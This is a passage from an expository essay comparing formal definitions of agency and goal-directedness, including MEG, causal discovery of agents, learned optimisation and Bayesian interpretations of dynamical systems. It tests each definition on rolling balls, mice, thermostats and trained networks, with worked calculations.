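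Other researchers also use evidence from inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that lacks the ability to reach it. They compared a language model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, and decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will settle whether it has goals, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

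### A ball in the mouse's place

MacDermott and colleagues do not apply their measure to a rolling ball, but the mouse calculation carries over to one without any change. Place a ball in the middle of a tray and toss a coin to decide whether to tilt the tray to the left or the right. The lower side takes the place of the cheese, and the ball's direction takes the place of the mouse's decision. Give the ball a utility of +1 for ending up on the lower side and −1 for the upper side. It always rolls down, so the best-fitting policy predicts it with certainty:

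MEG = ln 1 − ln ½ = 0.69

This is the highest possible score, well above the score of the mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five. A convection cell scores the same. If someone tosses a coin to decide which side of the bottom plate to heat slightly more, the fluid will rise on the warmer side every time.

The mouse's mistakes also have a physical counterpart. Surrounding molecules sometimes knock a microscopic bead out of the lower of two hollows and into the higher one. At equilibrium, the probability that the bead is in a given hollow is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the hollow's energy. This is the formula for MEG's imperfectly rational mouse, with −E as the utility and 1/kT as β. If the hollows differ in energy by 1.4kT, the bead is in the lower one 80% of the time. If a coin toss decides which hollow is lower, and the bead has time to settle, its MEG is 0.19 nats,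 the same as the mouse's.

The rule about causal influence does not exclude the ball, because the ball's direction affects the outcome. If someone holds the ball on the upper side, it does not end up on the lower side. MEG treats decisions as a hypothesis that the score is supposed to test, so refusing beforehand to call the ball's direction a decision would assume the answer.

Restoring the comparison with devices does not help either if the model has only these variables. There are only four fixed rules for choosing left or right in response to a signal from either side: always go left, always go right, go towards the signal, or go away from it. The ball and the successful mouse follow the same rule, so any method that uses only these variables must treat them alike. Only their behaviour in other situations can distinguish them.

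In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. He finds it incredible that physiology would reveal a feature that all these behaviours share and that behaviours unrelated to food lack. An observer then has a reason to mention the goal, because it unifies facts that no single mechanism unifies. A mouse that climbs, digs and gnaws its way to food passes this test. A ball fails because gravity accounts for all its movements in the same way, and the simple thermostat fails because one switch accounts for everything it does.

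Bennett's condition is the most promising way to exclude the ball, and it explains why the mouse is different. But it depends on what counts as a single mechanism. Someone could describe the mouse's whole nervous system as one mechanism, or divide a thermostat into several. A building controller that opens windows, lowers blinds and runs a boiler to keep the rooms at 20 °C would also pass, and it is unclear whether it should. The trained go network is even harder to classify, because the same weights produce all its moves, good and bad.

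One could build a similar demand into MEG by making the task harder. Suppose that in half the trials a ridge blocks the direct way to the lower side, and the only way there is to set off in the opposite direction and go round. A mouse looking for cheese behind a barrier can learn the detour. The ball rolls straight to the ridge and stops. It now makes the right choice in only half the trials, so its score for reaching the lower side drops from 0.69 to zero, while the mouse still scores 0.69 for reaching the cheese.

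The drop illustrates another limit that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system actually meets, so the score can change when those situations do. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate interventions might separate true goals from those that merely happen to fit. The same idea is behind the definition of agents as systems that would act differently if the consequences of their actions changed.

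The ball regains its full score of 0.69 if the observer is free to choose another utility function. Suppose the new function ranks a place against a ridge first, the lower side second and the upper side third. The ball then makes the best choice in every trial, with or without the ridge. A new trial with the ridge on the upper side would refute this function, because the ball would roll away from the top-ranked place. The observer could reply that the ball prefers only ridges on the lower side. Each further trial may require another amendment, until the utility function is only a longer description of how balls roll. The mouse's desire for cheese also needs amendments, such as when the mouse has just eaten or a cat is nearby, but each of them helps to predict what the mouse will do in other situations.

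## Agents as systems that would act differently if consequences changed

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Observed behaviour may not show whether a system meets this definition, because a ball and a mouse can follow exactly the same rule in every recorded trial.

The definition develops Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would still be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify this rock as an agent, because it uses only a system's actual behaviour. That method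 is also of little use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the description of that choice is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

### The mouse on ice

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means that changing A from outside, while holding everything else fixed, changes B or its probabilities. Such a change is called an intervention, and it can show whether an observed correlation is causal. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain.

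In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. With probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and each affects the next.

Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the probability of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. A graph that shows both kinds of variable is called a mechanised causal graph. Many causal models assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows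 between them, and treat an arrow from one of the world's mechanisms to a policy as the sign of an agent.

If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the two choices have these average values:

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1. The values of going left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The policy has responded to the cheese's mechanism, so the graph gets an arrow from that mechanism to the policy. The policy also responds to the ice. If the probability returns to 0.9 but the mouse now slips 80% of the time, going right is worth 0.26 and going left 0.74. A mouse that knows this would go left, because it would probably slide to the right.

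The mouse has to know about the change, so the change must last across trials. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly, so that it can learn the new odds from earlier trials. If someone moves the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has set off, the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy.

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. If cheese fell from the ceiling wherever the mouse happened to be, it would stop adjusting to the ice. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues pick out what they call terminal arrows. An arrow from an outcome's mechanism to a policy is terminal if it meets two conditions:

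1. The policy still responds to the mechanism when the outcome has no further effects.
2. The policy stops responding when the system's own choice has no effects.

The arrow from the cheese meets both conditions. It meets the first because nothing in the model depends on the cheese, and the second because a mouse whose choice made no difference to where it ended up would have no reason to follow the odds. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition because it disappears when position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

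### Three algorithms and five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure with three algorithms:

1. **Discovering the graph:** this algorithm takes in the results of interventions on all the variables, including the mechanisms. It gives out a mechanised causal graph with the terminal arrows marked.
2. **Identifying agents:** this one takes in that graph and gives out a game graph, which labels each variable as a decision, a utility or a matter of chance. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.
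3. **Identifying mechanisms:** this one works in reverse, from a game graph to a mechanised causal graph.

For a simple chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, with independent mechanisms, the procedure finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions. In outline, these are:

- Every agent has a decision that affects its own utility, and separate agents do not share utilities.
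- Agents choose the best policy after any change to the mechanisms.
- Agents do not switch between equally good policies without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

Some realistic cases break the first assumption. When a robot and a person share a utility, the algorithm labels them as one agent.

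The assumption about terminal arrows matters most for separating agents from physical processes, because it guarantees that only decisions respond in the way that marks a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms can recover agents in a world where only agents respond this way, but it does not show that our world is like that. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that under weaker assumptions the algorithm can produce false positives. A later abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

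### Thermostats and the people who design them

The candle flame fails the test, as the rock does. Normally, a candle that burns faster goes out sooner. Suppose a machine adds wax to the bottom of the candle, and adds more the faster the candle burns, so that burning faster now makes the flame last longer. As long as the wick, the air and the melted wax at the top stay the same, the flame burns exactly as before. It will shrink if wax runs short at the wick, but then it is responding to its present supply.

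Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room. When the temperature falls below 19 °C, the thermostat still switches the device on and keeps it running as the room gets colder. The thermostat is not an agent by itself because it has not adapted. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it to work the other way round, so the thermostat together with its creation process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward, as an agent, but they generally don't treat the frozen policy it produces as one.

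They regard this as an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, extended the idea to biology in a comment on zac_kenton's forum summary, *Discovering Agents* (2022). Our spinal reflexes would be different if our ancestors had evolved in other surroundings, so he saw a reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat results from its designers' decisions. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

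The second condition for a terminal arrow excludes the rock even when its creation process is included. Suppose a stream carries stones of many sizes into the pipe until one gets stuck. In a wider pipe, a larger stone would have got stuck, so the stream and its stones appear to adapt. But if a bypass kept the total flow of water constant whatever happened in the pipe, a stone that fits would still get stuck there, so blocking the flow does not affect the result. Natural selection meets the condition, because a colder climate would stop favouring thick fur if fur no longer affected survival.

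However, the appeal to creation attributes the goal to a larger system, which may have a different goal. A manufacturer that designs thermostats to make money would change the design if customers came to prefer cold rooms, so in a model that includes sales, the terminal arrow comes from sales and not from the temperature. In a critique on the forum page *discovering agents*, Roman Leventov also points out that most people think of an agent as a physical object, and that counting a thing together with the process that made it is very counterintuitive.

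In an essay from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues soften the distinction by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and how many kinds of environmental change and how many changes of goal it can handle. On this view, the mouse and the thermostat differ in how quickly adaptation happens and how much of it happens inside the system itself.

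### Tilting the valley

The ball in a valley is the hardest case for the definition. If the valley is tilted, rolling right leads somewhere new, and the ball rolls left. The ball seems to have changed its policy because its actions have different consequences.

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their remarks on physical laws suggest a reply. Their example of an independent mechanism is the effect of altitude on air temperature. Altitudes differ between countries, but the law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. Similarly, tilting the valley changes the slope under the ball but not the law that the ball accelerates down the slope. If the slope is one of the object-level variables, the ball's mechanism has not changed and there is no arrow into it.

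This reply is not enough on its own, because it could apply equally to the mouse. The laws governing the mouse's neurons do not change when the cheese moves, and with enough of its brain among the object-level variables, its choice too would follow from a fixed rule. The reply also fails if a modeller leaves out the slope, because tilting the valley then does change the ball's tendency to go left or right.

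A better answer is that the ball responds to the slope and not to what follows from rolling. Tilting the valley changes both, but an experimenter can separate them by using a track that slopes down to the right into a hollow 2 centimetres deep, with a low rise to the left and a hollow 5 centimetres deep beyond it. If the experimenter fills in or deepens either hollow, the ball still rolls to the right as long as the slope beneath it stays the same. If someone catches the ball and puts it in the same box whichever way it goes, its direction makes no difference to where it ends up, but tilting the track still changes its direction. The ball therefore fails the second condition for a terminal arrow even in a model that leaves out the slope. A convection cell fails in the same way, because fluid rises over the warmer part of the plate whether or not the heat it carries has any effect higher up.

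The difference between the mouse and the ball therefore persists under at least some redescriptions. Including the whole brain in the description may hide the mouse's adaptation, but an ordinary description of its choices and their results reveals it. The simple ball has no terminal arrow in either the fuller or the sparser description. Real mice may not pass perfectly, because the algorithms assume ideal agents and animals only approximate them. A hungry mouse, for example, might keep heading for the smell of cheese behind glass.

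A ball repeatedly dropped onto a ridge between a clay slope and a stone one comes closer to passing this test. Each roll down the clay deepens a groove near the top, which makes the ball more likely to go that way next time. If the materials were swapped, the ball would come to roll more often down the other side. If both sides were stone, its rolls would not deepen a groove, and it would go each way about equally often. If both were clay, early luck might determine which way it went more often. A simple learner that repeats whatever earned a reward behaves in much the same way, and luck can lock it into a habit too. One could accept the ridge as a very crude learner or add a requirement that excludes it. Kenton and colleagues' theorem does not show which option is right, because it assumes that only decisions respond to changes in their consequences.

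### The bead trees under the same test

The bead trees that move towards places with more charge are harder to exclude as agents than the simple ball, because their movements affect what happens to them next. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor the bead experimenters apply the counterfactual test to the trees, so the following analysis is not theirs.

A tree fails the second condition because it responds to where the charge is, regardless of whether its own movements put it there. Its tip drains charge from the oil and then swings towards oil that still has some. Changing how fast the oil recharges changes the swing, so the tree seems to adapt to the consequences of its actions in a model that contains only the tip's movements and their effects on the charge. If an experimenter could hold the charge in a fixed pattern that the tip could not drain, De Bari and colleagues' equation predicts that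 the tip would still move towards the charge, and would follow it if the experimenter shifted the pattern, even though going there would no longer change the supply.

Adding the charge to the tree's inputs leads to the same conclusion, because faster recharging changes the field but not the equation.

This conclusion depends on a model that does not yet reproduce everything the trees do, and a long series of trials could overturn it. If later trees avoided a highly charged place that had broken up earlier ones, while the surrounding field stayed the same, something in the dish would be carrying information about consequences from one trial to the next.

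### What the test requires

Applying the test to a real system requires knowing which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's summary, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be before it counts as a reason to fight. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt agreed that the method relies on dividing up the variables, but replied that repeated interactions often supply a natural division. For example, when a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, each choice and payout belongs to a single round, while the program's policy and the machines' odds carry over between rounds.

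This division works less well for systems that reflect on what they are doing. Leventov objects that a person may change policy in the middle of a round in response to a single event. He also argues that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its object-level variable. Everitt replies that the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes arguments about agency more exact even if nobody does.

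Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the variables in the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that two plausible choices of variables can give different answers about whether there is an agent at all.

Even with suitable variables, finding all the arrows can take many experiments. The mouse's graph has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 possible arrows. To check for one arrow, an experimenter varies one variable and watches another while holding the remaining four fixed, and may have to repeat this for every combination of those four variables' values. If each had only two values, there would be 16 combinations for each arrow, or 480 comparisons in all.

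The experimenter must also be able to inform the system of the change. This is easy with people, who understand language, and slower with a mouse, which has to learn from repeated trials. Measuring the mouse's settled policy exactly would take infinitely many trials. A mouse that has not yet noticed the new odds behaves like the rock, so a failure to adapt may mean either that a system has no goal or that it does not know what has changed. For an unfamiliar system such as a bead tree, it may be hard to say what would count as informing it.

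### Causal definitions since 2022

Other researchers have built on the counterfactual definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by how an agent would adapt its behaviour to interventions in its environment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency", and also requires the system to have a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. A system that adapts well enough may already meet this extra requirement, because *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that the best policies for a wide range of changes almost always reveal the causal structure behind the utility.

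If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal, so definitions based on optimal behaviour trivially count a ball or a flame as an agent. To close this loophole, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves optimally for some utility function and also changes the rule it follows when other mechanisms change. A ball whose direction always follows from the slope does not meet this definition.

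A system can meet the new condition even if its rule changes for reasons unrelated to consequences. A hinge that rusts in a damp climate responds differently to a push, so it would qualify if assigned a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues' second condition excludes the hinge, which would rust even if opening the door had no effects.

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a limit on finding agents by describing a system at a larger scale. Suppose a large-scale variable stands for many small parts, and none of the parts' rules respond to any other mechanism. If the large-scale description is valid and keeps every distinction among the variable's inputs, the variable is not a non-trivial agent. A thousand balls, for example, do not become an agent by being described as a team. The theorem does not rule out a mouse as an agent, because an everyday description of a mouse merges many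 brain states.

In other cases, a larger agent does appear. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning system made of an actor and a critic. The critic's only objective is to predict the reward of each action accurately, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part seeks reward, but the system as a whole seems to. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a coarser model with a single reward-seeking agent is a valid summary of the two-part model.

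They then simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much to pollute. They predicted how pollution would respond to changes in the citizens' preferences by treating each country as an agent. Compared with assuming no response, this reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote decided the outcome, but made the predictions 9.3% worse when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

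Causal influence by itself does not amount to having a goal, as LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) show in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. Their simple controller receives one of two equally likely challenges and has to produce the matching response. Its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, its memory 5% and its actuator 10%. The response is correct with probability

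(1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.788

A second controller reverses every action of the first and succeeds with probability 0.212. Exactly the same amount of information passes through each part of both controllers, so no measure of that information can distinguish them. LuValle and colleagues proved that a success rate of 0.788 still requires at least 0.25 bits to pass through every link when challenges are unpredictable and can affect the response only through this chain.

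The two controllers are a numerical version of the altered thermostat. Reversing the working controller's actuator also lowers its success rate from 0.788 to 0.212. A controller that could discover the change and reverse its own rule would return to 0.788, and this ability would make it an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measures agency by how much difference a system's possible actions can make to the outside world. A system that can do only one thing scores zero bits. Tsiokos also warns against treating an external schedule as the system's own choice. This mistake gives one model a score of 1 bit instead of the correct 0. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a tray tilts left or right, the direction of a ball on the tray varies by one bit, but the ball doesn't choose that direction.

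Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject this approach. They class Kenton and colleagues' definition among those that describe agents from the outside, and argue that predicting behaviour does not explain how a system initiates an act. They distinguish four levels of agency: having a goal, switching goals, generating goals and determining one's own actions. For the highest level, they propose that states such as desires follow their own laws and act on the physical parts through feedback. Their criticism applies better to Dennett than to Kenton and colleagues, whose interventions also test for causes. But those interventions show only that the mouse's policy depends on the odds of finding cheese, not what happens inside the mouse between learning the new odds and changing its policy.

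## Beliefs, models and search inside the system

Several definitions of optimisers and agents depend on a system's inner workings, so they can classify two systems differently even if both behave identically.

### Searching by a stored objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They wanted to know when a trained network is itself an optimiser, because its objective may then differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network learns to reach the doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to look for red things. If so, in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would navigate competently to the furniture.

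The convection cell fails both parts of the definition. The fluid does not compare possible flow patterns, and nothing in it stores a score for them. The ball and the flame fail for the same reasons. The training run passes, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers. They exclude bottle caps and most image classifiers. They also exclude plants, which they think only follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. Humans pass because their brains also run search algorithms.

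The definition excludes more than passive processes. A thermostat compares the temperature with a stored target but never compares alternatives, and a spinal reflex does even less. A program that finds a minimum in one step of algebra also fails, because it tries no candidates. The bacterium comes closer to meeting the definition because its tumbling amounts to trial and error, but each trial is a real movement through the water, not an option compared internally. The mouse qualifies only if its brain compares possible routes or actions before it moves.

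A chess program that searches through moves and a giant table that lists the same move for every position would play identically. Under a definition that requires search, only the program is an optimiser. This will seem arbitrary to anyone who thinks that goals are a matter of behaviour. A defender of the definition can reply that an engineer could give the program a new objective and let it search again, but would have to rewrite the whole table. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but they admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

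### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) objects that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. A selection process, such as a program that searches for good network weights, can try any option, get feedback on its quality and try again. Only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and each decision affects both the outcome and the choices that remain.

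The difference affects how one measures optimisation. If a program tries 1,023 random candidates and keeps the best, that candidate is on average in the top 1/1,024 of all the options, or about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's scale. The missile has no such list of options, so to score it an observer has to decide what else it could have done, and may also have to infer its objective.

Demski puts thermostats, plants and most guided missiles on the control side. Bottle caps are on neither side, because they have no meaningful sensors or actuators (parts that act on the surroundings). A chess program is on both. It has to play each real game well, and it does so by searching through possible moves. Demski thinks that things become agent-like somewhere before that stage. Applied to the test systems, the two ideas give these results:

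| Test system | Searches by a stored objective? | Corrects errors using sensors and actuators? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | No |
| Convection cell | No | No |
| Candle flame | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | No | Yes |
| Mouse | If it compares options before moving | Yes |
| Training run | Yes | Partly, in choosing what to try next |
| Trained network | Depends on what it has learned | Only when connected to a game or a robot |

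The second column of answers matches common opinion quite well, but it depends on what counts as a sensor. Demski gives no formal definition of the distinction between selection and control, and finds counterexamples to several candidates. One candidate defines selection by perfect feedback, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another requires only that earlier choices leave later options unchanged. Choosing between slot machines meets this condition, but it is still a control problem because every play wins or loses real money. Demski ends by suggesting that the distinction may classify kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object.

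Selection in this broad sense again includes some passive processes. Demski's simplest example is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. That description fits a gravel sieve, and also the start of convection, when chance disturbances of many widths appear in the fluid and the fastest-growing ones crowd out the rest. Hubinger and colleagues can exclude the fluid because no part of it stores a score separately from the currents. Read strictly, though, the same requirement also excludes natural selection, which stores no score for fitness. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as the optimiser that produced human brains, but only as an analogy.

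### States read as beliefs

Another approach looks inside a system for beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a "machine", which is anything with internal states that change, perhaps at random, in response to inputs. An observer interprets the machine by supplying two things:

- **A model**, which specifies how some hidden variable changes and how it produces the machine's inputs.
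- **An interpretation map**, which assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a probability for each value of the hidden variable.

The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one on a "plus" input and down by one on a "minus". Suppose the inputs come from a coin that lands on plus either 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each plus then multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by three. If the counter stands at *k*, the interpretation map assigns that hypothesis the probability

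3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ)

A counter that rises by one with each plus and falls by one with each minus can be interpreted as tracking the probability that a coin favours plus. If the coin is known to favour one side by 75% to 25%, that probability is 0.5 when the counter is at zero, 0.75 at one and 0.9 at two. A minus takes the counter from two back to one and the probability from 0.9 back to 0.75, as Bayes' rule requires. But the same counter is equally consistent with a coin that favours one side by 60% to 40%, in which case each plus multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the probability at two is 0.69. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's dynamics alone do not determine which interpretation is correct.

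A rock also has a consistent interpretation. If its state stays the same whatever hits it, an observer can say that it gives rain a probability of 0.3 and that the impacts carry no information about rain. This is consistent because the rock's belief never changes, as the model requires. Virgo and colleagues allow such interpretations but call them trivial. They note that every machine has one, and look for machines that also have non-trivial ones.

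This does not exclude all passive objects, because the ball in syrup has a non-trivial interpretation. Suppose its distance from the bottom halves each second, and that each second it also gets a push that moves it *s*/2 centimetres. Its position then follows the rule

x_new = (x + s) / 2

The ball's position can be treated as a best guess about a hidden quantity that drifts at random, with each *s* as a noisy measurement of that quantity. In this example, the drift and the measurement error follow bell curves, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 for each second's drift and 2 for the error. The guess starts with a variance of 1. After a second of drift its variance is 2, the same as the measurement's, so Bayes' rule weights the two equally. The new best guess is their average, and its variance is 1 again. A ball at 8 centimetres moves to 4 when *s* = 0 and then to 7 when *s* = 10,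 exactly as a Bayesian's estimate would change.

No such hidden quantity has to exist. Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to be consistent but mistaken about its surroundings, so the pushes could come from anywhere. A stricter definition could require the model to match the real environment, as the free energy principle does by deriving the model from the environment. That requirement would exclude the ball only if the pushes did not in fact measure such a quantity.

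The test is also too strict about rare errors. Virgo and colleagues show that if a finite machine can jump from any state to any other on any input, however rarely, then all its states must carry the same belief. Heat can occasionally flip bits in any physical memory, so a realistic model of a computer or a brain may have only trivial interpretations. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, and those would presumably tolerate rare errors.

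### Adding a goal

Reasoning is not enough for agency, because a system may reason without having a goal. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) therefore adds a decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the world has a hidden state. At each step the agent chooses an action, which together with the hidden state determines a reward and the probabilities of the next hidden state. The agent sees only a signal that depends on what happened. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible on average, with later rewards counting for less.

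A system solves a POMDP if its states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo call the system and the POMDP together an agent. They do not consider how the system came about, so the fact that people designed a thermostat does not affect whether it counts as part of an agent.

Biehl and Virgo's worked example comes from Edward Sondik. Here the hidden states are labelled A and B, the actions "bold" and "cautious", and the signals "high" and "low". In state B, the reward is 4 for bold and 3 for cautious. In state A, it is −4 for bold and 0 for cautious. Biehl and Virgo list these values with the opposite signs, as quantities to be minimised. The machine's internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. It outputs "bold" if *m* is below 0.1188 and "cautious" otherwise.

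Treat *m* as the probability that the hidden state is A, and suppose it is 0.5, so the machine is cautious. After a cautious action, the next state is A with probability 0.5 if the old one was A and 0.4 if it was B, which averages 0.45. The signal is then high 90% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. After a high signal, Bayes' rule gives

0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's own rule for a high signal, when *m* is at least 0.1188, is

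m_new = 1.8 − 72 / (5m + 60)

This also gives 0.648, although hidden states and probabilities don't appear in the rule. A low signal instead takes *m* to 0.12. A second one takes it to about 0.105, and the machine then switches to "bold". If only the next reward mattered, the machine should be bold whenever *m* is below 0.2. The best threshold is lower because an action also affects the next state and how informative the signal is.

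The ball in syrup also passes a continuous version of this test. If its position is its output, and the reward is minus the squared distance between that output and the hidden quantity, then the best output is the best guess of that quantity, which is where the ball already is. The ball therefore counts as an agent whose goal is to report the hidden quantity, even though that quantity may not exist.

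McGregor and colleagues, whose no-go theorem produces a contrived goal for every deterministic policy, reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. They found that every system can be interpreted, at least trivially, as having goals and beliefs. They also proved that if a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, the rest of the policy after each step is optimal for an updated version of that environment, so an observer can always attribute beliefs that change in an orderly way.

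These beliefs can differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. On its first step it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y, but it cannot tell which room it is in. After that, only action A succeeds in room X, and only action B succeeds in room Y. The best choice is B, because in room X the system has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were certain of being in room Y, although the probability of that is 0.1. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", because the system updates its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded.

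McGregor and colleagues show in their second paper that this orderly updating can break down when memory is limited. They use the puzzle of an absent-minded driver who cannot remember which exits they have passed, and whose best policy is to choose at random. They do not claim that a system reasons with the beliefs an observer attributes to it.

### What a good regulator has to contain

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. If they were right, having a model might be a sign that a system is goal-directed. But Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only some regulators, and that researchers have built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model.

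Their own theorem covers every regulator but uses a weaker notion of a model. The observer picks a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment, such as those where the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves that part once inside. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to its inputs. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers the simple robots.

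A ball at rest in a valley is a good regulator too if the observer chooses "at the bottom" as the good set. The definition is also almost symmetrical, so one could as easily call the room a good regulator of the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this and hold that the goal comes from the observer, while the patterns that make an interpretation possible really belong to the system.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines control theory's stricter notion of a model, in which one system models another if its states follow a simplified version of the other's changes. A tide clock that keeps time with the sea without measuring it is a model in this sense. The paper proves that such a model always has a Bayesian interpretation, but one in which observations do not affect the beliefs. Even this stricter notion has a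 trivial case. A clock carries no information about the weather, yet it "models" the combination of itself and the weather, because ignoring the weather leaves the clock's own state.

### Theorems about world models

Stronger theorems start from good performance in many different conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, considers an agent that makes a single decision in an environment of variables that cause one another. Someone changes the environment with "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or reversing it. The theorem assumes that:

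- The decision affects the agent's utility but not the environment.
- No single policy is best for every version of the environment.
- The agent has an optimal policy for every local intervention and every random mixture of them.

For almost all such problems, the agent's policies then determine the complete causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility. If the policies fall slightly short of optimal, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies.

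The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain and wins if it is right. An experimenter forces rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent switches its bet from "dry" to "rain" at *q* = 0.2, the total probability of rain must be one half at that point. The natural probability *p* therefore satisfies 0.2 + 0.8*p* = 0.5, so the experimenter can infer from the bets alone that the agent's estimate of *p* is 0.375.

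The first assumption excludes most of what a mouse does, since moving changes where the mouse is and what it can do next. In 2025, Richens, David Abel and colleagues proved a related result for agents that act over many steps. They assumed an environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed rules and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Under these assumptions, an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a model of how its actions change the environment, though an agent with only one-step goals need not.

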